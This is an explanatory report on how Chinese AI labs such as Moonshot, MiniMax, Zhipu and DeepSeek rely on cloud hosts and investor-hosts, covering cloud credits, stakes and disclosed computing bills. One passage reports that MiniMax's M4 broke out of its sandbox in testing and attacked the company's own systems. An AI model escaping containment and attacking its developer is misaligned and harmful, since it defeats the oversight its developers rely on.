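# Chinese AI labs' dependence on Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and state-linked clouds

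## The labs, their clouds and why the host matters

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese AI labs, companies that train their own large language models. These models write text and computer code on request. Training one takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the three labs rent most of their chips from cloud companies, which sell time on machines in their data centres. Among these cloud companies, Alibaba owns stakes in Moonshot and MiniMax, and Tencent owns stakes in all three labs. Both also develop models that compete with the labs' models.

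Here, a lab's *host* is the company that owns or runs the data centre where the lab trains or runs its models, and an *investor-host* is a host that also owns shares in the lab. A lab that keeps its most valuable work on another company's machines may be open to pressure from that company and perhaps, through it, from the Chinese government. This usually matters to the lab's shareholders and customers, but it would matter to many more people if one lab's AI became far more capable than everyone else's.

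### The three labs

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. Its models are called Kimi. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Moonshot claimed that only the best models from the US labs Anthropic and OpenAI outperformed it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot is still private and is valued at about US$50 billion. It plans a Hong Kong listing between January and March 2027, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

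Researchers from Tsinghua founded Zhipu in 2019. The company is known abroad as Z.ai and makes the GLM series of models. Chang (2026) reported on the June 2026 release of GLM-5.2 in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!* concludes from the company's listing documents that state-owned telecom companies and other public bodies account for a good part of its sales.

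Yan Junjie, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, set up MiniMax's parent company in 2021. Consumers know MiniMax for the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. Its language models form the M series, and the newest is M4, from December 2026. MiniMax also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June it and Zhipu were preparing second listings on the Chinese mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

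Share sales help labs pay for computing. By the end of June Zhipu had used more than 93% of the net proceeds of its Hong Kong listing, much of it on model research and computing infrastructure, according to Cheng's *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*. The stock market has since become a less dependable source of money. Zhipu's shares fell more than 85% from their June peak and MiniMax's dropped below their issue price in November, according to The Straits Times, though M4 then lifted MiniMax's shares by as much as 48% in a day. A lab that struggles to raise cash has more reason to welcome an investor that can provide computing.

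### The cloud companies

Alibaba, the e-commerce group, has long been China's largest seller of cloud computing. It also designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head and develops the Qwen models. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, runs a large cloud business. Baidu, the search engine company, sells cloud services built around AI, running partly on chips from its unit Kunlunxin. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, runs a cloud and makes Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to those of the US company Nvidia. According to the market research firm IDC, Huawei had 28% of China's data-centre AI chip market in the first half of 2026 and Kunlunxin had 4% (The Standard, *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin may defer HK IPO in 2027*, 2026).

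There are also state-linked clouds, which belong to state-owned companies such as China Telecom and China Mobile or to city governments.

### What a lab rents, and why

A finished model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. *Training* sets the weights. In the first and usually largest stage, pre-training, the system goes through an enormous body of text, predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly after every error. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the system adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Serving*, or inference, means running the finished model for users, which doesn't change the weights.

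All of this is mostly multiplication, too much for ordinary processors to do in a useful time. AI chips do many multiplications at once and have very fast memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) beside the processor. No single chip can hold a model with trillions of parameters, so engineers split the model across many chips and connect them with fast cables into a *cluster*.

For the whole reinforcement-learning stage of M1, an older model from 2025, MiniMax rented 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about three weeks. It estimated the rent at $534,700, or roughly $2 per chip per hour, according to systems-analysis.ru. This is the company's own figure and excludes pre-training, failed experiments and salaries. Buying the chips would have cost many times as much, and MiniMax would still have owned them when it had less use for them.

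Labs need very different amounts of computing from month to month, which is the most obvious reason to rent. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and describes this to investors as a "light-asset" strategy, ChinaTalk found. Zhipu spent heavily on hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud companies. US export controls are another reason to rent, because they keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers, while a data centre abroad may have such chips for hire. However, US rules in force since 19 November 2026 further restrict Chinese organisations' remote access to advanced computing, according to 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026).

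Renting does not guarantee enough chips. Cheng recounts that within 48 hours of Kimi K3's release, requests nearly reached the limits of Moonshot's clusters, and the company temporarily stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. Subscribers to Zhipu's GLM-5 hit usage limits at peak times after its release in February. A lab in that position needs a host that can supply spare machines at short notice.

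### One model, from the training run to a user's request

MiniMax's M4, for example, has 2.74 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up about 2.7 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

**Pre-training.** MiniMax's engineers send their program and the training text to a rented cluster. The weights start as random numbers in the chips' memory and change with every training step. At intervals the program saves a full copy of them, called a checkpoint, to storage so that a broken chip does not wipe out weeks of work. At this stage, every version of the weights is in the host's building unless the lab copies checkpoints elsewhere. It is not entirely clear which chips MiniMax used to pre-train M4. *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, states that M4 was not trained on Chinese chips. MiniMax is vaguer in its announcement of M4, where it mentions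 hitting power limits on "multiple chip platforms" in pre-training and later stages, which is compatible with several generations of Nvidia chips.

In reinforcement learning, copies of the half-finished model work on tasks in sandboxes, which are sealed-off test computers. MiniMax ran up to about a million of them. One set of chips generates the attempts, which is the same work as serving, and the training program uses the results to update the weights and send out a new version. The weights are therefore in at least two places at once, possibly on different kinds of chip. MiniMax trained specialist models for 28 domains this way and then merged them. This stage used 20% as much computing as pre-training, and reinforcement learning and evaluation together account for 30–40% of MiniMax's research and development computing. So chips that can only serve models are still useful for research,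 and a host that offers only serving also has some power over a lab's progress.

MiniMax copies the finished weights to the data centres that will answer users, each of which needs a complete copy. Its M4 model runs on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and on the Zhenwu M890 SuperNode, a system from Alibaba's T-Head, so the hardware behind a given answer may come from one of MiniMax's own shareholders. A user's request goes to one of these sites, where the chips process the prompt, store intermediate results and then compute the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By MiniMax's measurements, an Ascend 950DT produces 1,589 tokens per second when each user receives 100 per second, or about sixteen users per chip. The host's machines handle both the weights and the answer, while the user receives only the answer.

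**Publication.** MiniMax began selling access to M4 on 3 December and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). M4 would then be an *open-weight model*, like its predecessor M3, whose page gives a download command. A host has much less to gain by copying a model that anyone can download. Publication also lets any cloud with suitable chips offer the model, so users can more easily do without a particular host.

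Between the end of training and publication, though, only the lab, its hosts and perhaps a few outside testers have copies of a model. Some versions stay private for longer. Mediasat reports that in tests M4 found unknown security holes, broke out of its sandbox and attacked MiniMax's own systems, and that MiniMax reduced some of these abilities in the public model. MiniMax will give a separate "Cyber" edition only to security research institutions that meet its requirements. A copy of such a model on a host's disks would be valuable. Encryption can protect weights in storage, but how much a host could read while the chips calculate with them depends on the hardware and on who administers it.

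### What a takeoff lead would be

Leads in AI have so far been short. Rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff, and train their own models on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. Cheng therefore argues that no technological lead can be assumed to last, and cites Kimi K3 as an example. Within a month of Kimi K3's release, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had a model that scored lower overall but cost less than a tenth as much per task.

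A *takeoff lead* is a lead a lab has while AI is speeding up AI research, so the gap may widen instead of being closed by copying. Suppose Lab A is six months ahead of Lab B. If both work at the same pace, the gap after another six months is at most six months, and copying has probably narrowed it. Now suppose A's models double the speed of A's research while B's pace stays the same. After six months, A has done a year's worth of work and B has done half a year's, so the gap has grown to a year of ordinary research. A could use the resulting better models to speed up its research again.

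A lab that uses AI systems as researchers needs chips to run many of them and to test their ideas, since most ideas in AI research need a trial training run before anyone knows whether they work. If the lab's chips are already busy, most new ideas will have to wait. Paying customers compete for the same machines. A lab in the middle of a takeoff would probably want far more computing power, and quickly. If it rents its chips, this is when it depends most on its cloud provider.

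Whether any lab will get such a lead is disputed. AI models already do some AI research work, and MiniMax calls M4 a leader among Chinese and open models in areas including RSI (recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reports that the company also claims first place among open-source models on tests of post-training, the tuning of a model after pre-training. These are MiniMax's own claims, and a good score on a research test doesn't show that a model can double a lab's speed. Sceptics can argue that waiting for chips will keep research near its usual pace, or that copying will remain faster than discovery.

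The leading lab might not be Chinese. Mediasat reports that MiniMax admits M4 lags well behind the best foreign models, and that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence expects the US lead to grow next year. The difference in computing is large. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing services in 2025, while Moonshot raised about $3 billion from investors between January and May 2026, according to Cheng. A Chinese lab seems more likely to lead its domestic rivals than the world, but a domestic lead would be enough to interest a host or a ministry.

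### Three grades of command

This report uses *command* for the power a host might have over a lab, because "control" is too vague. It distinguishes three grades of command, each stronger than the last.

- To **know** is to find out what the lab has. A host sees from its own bills and machines how many chips a lab uses and when. Knowing more than that, such as how good an unreleased model is, or having its weights, takes access that the host may or may not have.
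- To **deny** is to take away the means to go on, by refusing more chips, ending a contract or switching off a service. How much this hurts depends on how fast the lab can move. ChinaTalk counts eight cloud suppliers in MiniMax's listing documents, Chinese and Singaporean.
- To **direct** is to decide what the lab does: which model it trains next, who may use it, whether it publishes the weights.

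A cloud provider's ability to cut off a lab's computing power does not by itself let the provider direct the lab, but a lab with no alternative host may give in to a credible threat. Owning shares in a lab is a separate way to gain influence over it, though a stake often gives less control than its size suggests. At MiniMax, for instance, the founder's special shares carry ten votes each on most matters, according to the company's listing document.

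There are two claims to test. The first is that the host controls the lab, so that Alibaba, for example, could direct Moonshot or MiniMax, or at least deny them what they need to keep a lead. The second is that the Chinese state controls the lab through the host. For this to be true, the host must have that power and the state must be able to make the host use it. The host must also add something to the state's own power, because a government that can give orders to the lab directly has little need for the host, except perhaps to act faster or without the lab's knowledge.

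## Cloud investors that pay partly in computing power

Alibaba paid for part of its large stake in Moonshot with time on its own machines, so the same investment made it both a shareholder and a supplier of computing. Tencent also owns shares in several labs, but it is much less clear that it hosts them. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, avoided outside investors until 2026 and trained on chips that its parent company owned. These cases help to separate the influence of owning shares from the influence of owning the computers.

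### How cloud credits work

A cloud company can pay for a lab's shares with *cloud credits* instead of cash. The credits let the lab use the company's computers up to a stated value.

In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company invests $100 million in a lab for 10% of its shares, paying $60 million in cash and $40 million in cloud credits.

1. The cloud company sends the lab $60 million and opens an account for it with a credit balance of $40 million. The lab issues the shares.
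2. The lab trains a model on the cloud company's chips. At the cloud company's prices this costs $25 million, so the balance falls to $15 million. No cash changes hands.
3. The cloud company records $25 million of cloud revenue, since it has delivered a service and has already received shares in payment.
4. The lab spends the other $15 million of credits on serving users, and the cloud company records that as revenue too. From then on the lab has to pay cash or move its work elsewhere.

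The cloud company now owns shares that it bought for $100 million and has reported $40 million of sales, though it sent the lab only $60 million in cash. It also had to pay for electricity, staff and wear on the chips. If the chips would have been idle otherwise, the credits may have cost it only about $10 million. If it turned away paying customers to make room for the lab, the credits cost it much more.

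The cloud company first records a $100 million investment and a $40 million obligation to provide services. As the lab uses the machines, the obligation shrinks and the same amount becomes revenue. The lab starts with $40 million of prepaid computing, which becomes a research or operating cost as it is used. The lab can therefore report $40 million of computing costs without paying cash, and the cloud company can report growth that it financed itself. Readers of the cloud company's accounts can't easily tell these sales from sales to customers who pay with their own money.

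US cloud companies have got a similar result with cash. Microsoft and Amazon transferred money to AI start-ups that had agreed to spend it on the investor's cloud, according to *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a 2024 Financial Times article reposted by Futu. One person told the newspaper that Alibaba's money instead sits in an escrow account, set aside for one purpose, and never reaches the start-up, and that Alibaba can count it as incoming revenue. In an emergency, a lab with cash could break its agreement, rent chips elsewhere and argue about damages later, which a lab with only credits couldn't do.

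Credits can pay for training, storage and serving, but not for salaries, advertising or chips, so a lab cannot use them to build up its own machines. Advertising was a large cost for Moonshot in 2024. Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI* (2024) cites a Sina Technology estimate that Moonshot spent about 10 yuan on advertising per new Kimi user, or 12–13 yuan including the computing to answer the user's questions. Credits could have covered the two or three yuan of computing. Moonshot and Alibaba have not published the terms of their credits, so it is unclear whether they expire or whether Moonshot could transfer unused ones.

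The value of credits also depends on the host's prices. If the host in the example charges $2.50 per chip-hour (one chip for one hour) and other clouds charge $2, then $40 million of credits buys 16 million chip-hours, which the lab could have rented elsewhere for $32 million. The lab has effectively sold $100 million of shares for $92 million. This is a concern for Chinese labs. One person with knowledge of the deals said that labs relied more on domestic internet companies for money than earlier AI start-ups had, and so had less power to negotiate cloud prices (Futu).

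Labs accept credits anyway because chips are scarce. "Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," a Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times, adding that Alibaba had a cluster of 10,000 chips and that access to one that size was very hard to get. Alibaba had bought large numbers of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips before US rules stopped their sale to China, and it offered credits to earn money from the chips before newer ones made them less valuable. Credits also brought customers to its cloud business, which had been growing slowly since 2022.

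### Alibaba's stake in Moonshot

In February 2024 Alibaba led a fundraising round of about $1 billion that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion. The company's Kimi chatbot had been open to the public for about three months, and investors had valued the company at $300 million when it first raised money, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024). Alibaba put in $800 million. Two people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that just under half of this was cloud credits, and Alibaba declined to comment.

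The size of the stake is better documented. Alibaba reported in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) that it invested about $0.8 billion during the year to March 2024 for approximately 36% of Moonshot, in preferred stock. Preferred shareholders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails or is sold, and they can often veto some decisions. Alibaba did not specify its rights in the report. At a valuation of $2.5 billion, $800 million would buy only 32%. Alibaba may have bought some of its shares earlier at a lower price, since the reported figure is a total for the year.

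At the roughly $2 per chip-hour that MiniMax paid for H800s in 2025, the $400 million in credits would buy 200 million chip-hours, enough to run 10,000 chips continuously for a little over two years. Prices in 2024 were probably higher, so the credits may not have lasted as long. Even so, this was a great deal of computing for a company less than a year old, and Moonshot could get it only from Alibaba.

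Alibaba's percentage has probably fallen since then. When a company sells new shares, the existing shareholders keep the shares they have but own a smaller part of the company. If new investors buy 10% of a lab, a shareholder who had 36% and buys nothing more is left with 90% of that, or 32.4%. Moonshot has sold shares many times:

| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
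| May 2024 | unknown | $3 billion |
| May 2026 | about $2 billion | over $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Since summer 2026 | still raising | $50 billion |

The May 2026 figures come from etnet's *「AI六小虎」月之暗面據報將拆除紅籌架構，為港上市鋪路* (2026) and the July figures from The Standard's *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August* (2026), both citing Bloomberg. The new investors seem to have bought about 10% of the company in each of these two rounds. If Alibaba bought nothing, those rounds alone would have reduced its 36% stake to about 29%. The table leaves out other rounds, including one at the end of 2025, which would have reduced the stake further. But Alibaba may have bought more shares to keep its stake up.

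The cloud investors' current percentage stakes in Moonshot are not public. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* names Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned China Mobile as investors but doesn't give the size of their stakes. Moonshot will probably have to publish its main shareholders' percentages when it lists in Hong Kong.

A 20% stake in Moonshot would be worth $7 billion at the July valuation of $35 billion, almost nine times what Alibaba paid for its original 36%. This gives Alibaba a strong reason to avoid ruining the lab.

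### The 20,000 Nvidia chips

In July 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. According to Rooprai's summary for Reuters, this cluster provides a key portion of the computing behind the Kimi models, and Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud. Reuters could not independently confirm the story.

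Alibaba denied only the claim about H200s, the most capable chips in Nvidia's Hopper generation. A spokesperson called "the alleged supply of H200 chips" to Moonshot "completely groundless". Alibaba neither denied providing 20,000 Nvidia processors nor said which ones they were, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. The H800, which Alibaba bought in bulk before the US rules changed, is also a Hopper chip. A cluster of H800s would fit both Bloomberg's report that the chips were Hopper and Alibaba's denial, though Alibaba has not confirmed this. The size of the cluster matters more to Moonshot's dependence on Alibaba than the chip model does.

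At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips running continuously would cost about $350 million a year. The 2024 credits would have covered little more than a year of that, so unless Alibaba has given Moonshot more credits, Moonshot probably now pays for much of this computing in cash. If so, the credits brought Moonshot to Alibaba's cloud, and it stayed as an ordinary customer. By this estimate, a year's rent is worth about as much to Alibaba as 1% of Moonshot's shares.

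It is also unclear how firmly Alibaba expects its portfolio companies to use its cloud. The expectation could be a clause in the investment contract, with penalties, or something Alibaba's managers say to founders. MiniMax, another Alibaba investment, also has a cloud contract with it but uses several other suppliers. A person familiar with Moonshot's purchasing told Bloomberg that Moonshot has access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. So Alibaba does not seem to require labs to use its cloud exclusively.

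Alibaba also had a reason to keep its best machines for its own Qwen models. According to Bloomberg's sources, Kimi had overtaken Qwen on important performance measures, and some Alibaba staff were disappointed because both teams had access to comparable training resources. If accurate, this is some evidence against the idea that an investor-host will hold back a lab as soon as the lab does better than its own team. But Bloomberg did not name its sources, and they described a period when Kimi's success also raised the value of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot. The competition has become more direct since then. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that it beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba did not publish the model's weights.

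### Why Moonshot ran short after Kimi K3

The Alibaba cluster was large, but Moonshot still ran short of computing power after releasing Kimi K3. On 19 July 2026, it suspended new consumer subscriptions and kept the available machines for customers who were already paying. It later reopened subscriptions.

Cheng suggests that the shortage may have had a lasting effect. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 both appeared in the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. K3 entered the top ten only briefly, and Cheng thinks that its cost and the limited computing capacity may explain this. People may just have preferred cheaper models, so the ranking alone is not enough to tell whether the shortage played a part.

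Moonshot had money but lacked machines it could start using within days. It held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in cash at the end of 2025, raised about $3 billion more by May and then closed the $3.5 billion round in July. There is no report that Moonshot asked Alibaba for more chips that week or that Alibaba refused. But the episode shows that a fast-growing lab can run out of computing power even when no host intends to harm it. A host that wanted to harm a lab could do so by claiming to have no spare chips, and the lab would find it hard to prove otherwise.

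Moonshot then published K3's weights, and by 29 July both Alibaba's cloud and Huawei's Ascend system supported the model, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). With the weights, other companies can serve requests that Moonshot lacks the capacity to handle, and they may keep much of the revenue, depending on the licence. Moonshot has since been in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about letting them host K3 for a share of revenue, according to sources cited in The Straits Times. These deals would help Moonshot serve its users but would not give it chips for training its next model.

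For training, Moonshot may have turned to a much less established supplier. In November 2026 Bloomberg described financing documents for an August deal in which Moonshot rents 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China without a licence. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan to buy them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner and neither took part in nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records, which could mean that someone corrected a mistake or wanted to hide the deal.

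If the deal is real, it covers only about 256 chips, since servers of this type normally have eight each. That is just over 1% of the number that Alibaba reportedly supplies, though each B300 is much faster than a Hopper chip. The rent is 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimates is about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. A lab that pays such prices for a few hundred chips would struggle to replace 20,000 at short notice.

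### Tencent and Baidu

Tencent invested in Moonshot shortly after Alibaba did. Osawa and Liu reported in *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China's OpenAI* that Moonshot was in talks with investors including Tencent at a valuation of $3 billion, and Pandaily named Tencent as a new investor in May 2024. Tencent also owns shares in MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai lab StepFun. By 2024, Alibaba had also invested in Zhipu and 01.ai.

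Nobody has documented a hosting contract between Tencent and either Moonshot or StepFun, or reported that Tencent paid for its Moonshot shares in cloud credits. Tencent may be one of the cloud suppliers of Zhipu and MiniMax, but its shares in them are not evidence of this. Until someone documents a contract, it is safer to treat Tencent only as an investor in Moonshot and StepFun. An investor can ask a lab's managers for information and perhaps vote on some decisions, but it cannot switch off machines that belong to another company.

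News reports on Moonshot's funding rounds do not name Baidu as an investor, and there does not seem to be a documented Baidu stake in Zhipu, MiniMax or StepFun. There is also no documented contract under which Baidu hosts Moonshot or StepFun. Baidu could still rent computers to any of these labs, which would give it a host's access to their work without a shareholder's interest in their success.

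Cloud companies often announce that they "support" or "offer" a lab's model, which can be mistaken for a hosting relationship. In February 2025, Huawei's cloud began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on a Saturday and Tencent's cloud followed the next day, according to 24 Chasa's *„Тенсент“ и „Хуауей“ интегрираха модела за изкуствен интелект на DeepSeek*. Both companies were running R1's published weights for their own customers. This gave them no access to DeepSeek's training runs or unpublished models, and they could not have slowed its research by withdrawing the service.

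### How DeepSeek avoided a host

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed the lab through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which trades using computer models (Techzine's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek is set to raise 6 billion euros* (2026)). High-Flyer had bought Nvidia chips for its own work. DeepSeek trained its models on the fund's machines, so no cloud company could see the unfinished models or stop the training runs.

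In February 2025 DeepSeek considered taking outside money for the first time because it needed more chips and servers for its fast-growing chatbot, and Alibaba was interested in investing, according to The Information, as cited in Euro2day's *H Αlibaba εξετάζει επένδυση στην DeepSeek*. Moonshot had been in much the same position a year earlier, but DeepSeek waited until 2026 to raise money and could then set unusual terms.

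DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. They got no votes and agreed to keep their investment for five years, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Only China's state-backed AI investment fund invested directly and has votes. Liang reportedly put in about 20 billion yuan. Tencent was considering investing 10 billion yuan for a stake of less than 3%. Reuters could not verify these details, although The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) gives the same terms and credits The Information for the size of the round.

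DeepSeek held a second funding round in the autumn. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* puts the total at about 100 billion yuan, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the biggest investors. CATL planned to invest 10 billion yuan, twice its first contribution, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026). It is unclear whether the second group of investors also gave up their votes.

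There is no report that any investor in either round paid in cloud credits, or that DeepSeek promised to use Tencent's cloud. A private contract could contain such a promise, but it would be a strange one because DeepSeek has begun to spend more on building its own AI data centres. It is also working with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026), so it is not relying on Nvidia alone for the chips in those data centres.

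Tencent's investments in Moonshot and DeepSeek suggest that a cloud company's position in a lab can vary widely with what the lab needs when it sells shares. In early 2024 Moonshot was less than a year old and immediately needed a large computing cluster, so it sold more than a third of itself to a company that had one. DeepSeek already had chips, well-known models and a rich founder, and investors offered it more money than it had first asked for. Few labs could copy DeepSeek. A lab without a hedge fund behind it would need a great deal of cash before it could train on its own machines, and the easiest investors to find may be cloud companies that would rather give credits than cash.

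DeepSeek owns machines but still depends on others. It has to buy chips, and the US government limits what Nvidia may sell to it, while Huawei has to divide its output among many customers. The state's fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights in the first funding round.

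## What MiniMax and Zhipu disclose about their computing bills

Unlike DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu rent most of their chips. Both are listed in Hong Kong, so they have to publish part of what they pay. MiniMax reports each year what it buys from Alibaba, one of its shareholders. Zhipu has reported its total spending on computing for research, but not which companies receive the money. These figures are the best public measures of how much a Chinese lab depends on its cloud providers, though they cover only spending and are little guide to how much power the providers have over the lab.

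### Why MiniMax has to publish its Alibaba contract

MiniMax's cloud contract with Alibaba is a *connected transaction* under Hong Kong's listing rules, which means a deal between a listed company and an insider, such as a director or a shareholder with 10% or more. Alibaba held 11.36% of MiniMax in August 2026, according to MiniMax's shareholder circular *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026).

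The rules exist because a large shareholder can profit from a deal that is bad for the company. If Alibaba overcharged MiniMax by $10 million, for example, its cloud business would gain the full amount, while Alibaba would bear only about $1.1 million of the loss through its stake in MiniMax. The other shareholders would bear the rest.

To prevent this, the company must announce the contract and set an *annual cap*, the most it may spend under the contract in a year. If the deal exceeds 5% of the company's size on any of several measures, the company must also send shareholders a circular with an independent adviser's opinion, and shareholders without an interest in the deal must approve it. Independent directors and the auditors check the spending every year. A company that expects to exceed its cap must repeat the process. MiniMax was unlikely to stay under 5%, since the cap it proposed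 for 2026 is nearly four times its 2025 revenue.

These measures protect shareholders against a bad price, but they do much less to protect a lab's access to computing power, because a cap limits what MiniMax may spend and does not oblige Alibaba to supply anything.

The 10% threshold also limits what the public can learn. Tencent owns MiniMax shares too, but MiniMax does not list it as an insider, so a cloud contract between the two could stay private. Alibaba could fall below the threshold. Its stake was 13.66% shortly before the listing and would drop to 9.46% if MiniMax issued all the new shares that it asked in August for permission to issue. MiniMax had no concrete plan to issue them, but it was also preparing a second listing on the mainland, which would normally mean new shares. Below 10%, Alibaba would probably stop counting as an insider, and MiniMax could stop publishing its Alibaba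 bill even as the bill kept growing.

As a private company, Moonshot has none of these duties. If Alibaba still owns at least 10% when Moonshot lists in Hong Kong, the size of its cloud contract with Alibaba should become public.

### What MiniMax pays Alibaba, and what Alibaba pays back

MiniMax has used Alibaba's cloud since 2022. Alibaba in turn pays to use MiniMax's models through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

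| Period | MiniMax paid Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba paid MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.1 million | $41,376 |
| 2024 | $10.0 million | $33,284 |
| 2025 | $75.9 million | $341,244 |
| First half of 2026 | $75.6 million | $501,704 |

MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba grew more than sevenfold in 2025, while its research and development spending grew by only 33.8%, to $252.8 million. The purchases equaled about 5% of research and development spending in 2024 and 30% in 2025, so most of the increase came from MiniMax moving work to Alibaba rather than from its general growth. Before its listing, MiniMax told investors that it had compared several cloud providers and bought more from Alibaba because of its prices, technical compatibility and reliability.

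MiniMax went from spending very little with Alibaba to making it a major supplier in about a year, which is some evidence of how fast a lab can change hosts. It could presumably leave as quickly if another cloud company had enough spare chips, but a lab that had just lost its host couldn't wait for a good offer, as a lab moving by choice can.

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax paid Alibaba about $150 for every dollar it received. Alibaba's purchases are too small to give MiniMax any real hold over it. MiniMax expects them to grow, as Alibaba puts MiniMax's speech models into its media services and its text models into its software, and has proposed much higher caps for this contract as well:

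| Year | Cap on MiniMax's cloud purchases: old | Proposed | Cap on Alibaba's API purchases: old | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $115 million | $300 million | $0.65 million | $7.5 million |
| 2027 | $125 million | $400 million | $1.0 million | $22 million |
| 2028 | $135 million | $500 million | $1.5 million | $33 million |

The API forecast looks optimistic. It assumes that Alibaba's payments nearly double every month from July to December 2026, mainly because of M4, a new model much larger than M3. At that rate, about half of that period's $7 million would fall in December, the month M4 went on sale. Even if Alibaba reached all these caps, MiniMax would still be allowed to pay Alibaba 15 times as much in 2028 as Alibaba paid MiniMax.

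MiniMax set the old cloud caps in December 2025, when it expected its demand to grow by at least 15% over the next three years. By the end of June 2026 it had used 65.7% of that year's cap. A lab that misjudges its needs this badly within eight months will find it hard to reserve the right amount of computing, and may have to ask its host for more at short notice.

### How MiniMax arrived at $300 million

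Gram Capital, the independent adviser, checked the 2026 cap with a short calculation:

1. MiniMax paid Alibaba $75.6 million in the first half of 2026. Doubling this gives $151.2 million for the year.
2. In July MiniMax raised about $2.03 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds (loans that lenders can turn into shares). It set aside 80% of this, or $1,621 million, for AI infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027. Over 17.5 months, that is $92.6 million a month of extra spending.
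3. Alibaba's bill equalled 30% of research spending in 2025, and 30% of $92.6 million is $27.8 million a month.
4. Over the five and a half months from mid-July to December, the extra comes to $152.9 million.
5. The total is $304.1 million, close to the proposed cap of $300 million.

Gram Capital gives the inputs and the total but not the number of months used in step 4. It almost certainly used five and a half, which reproduces its total exactly.

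The 30% share may be too high. MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The Alibaba bill was about 25% of that, and using 25% in steps 3 and 4 gives a total of about $281 million. MiniMax was also spending the new money a little more slowly than the formula assumes. By 21 August, a little over five weeks after the share sale, it had used about $93 million of the research portion, or roughly $75 million a month. Both differences are small, and the cap should leave some margin.

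The caps for the next two years are more doubtful. MiniMax based them on the 33.8% growth in its research spending in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 that spending was 138.8% higher than a year earlier. If it keeps growing nearly that fast and Alibaba's share stays the same, the $400 million cap for 2027 will also be too low.

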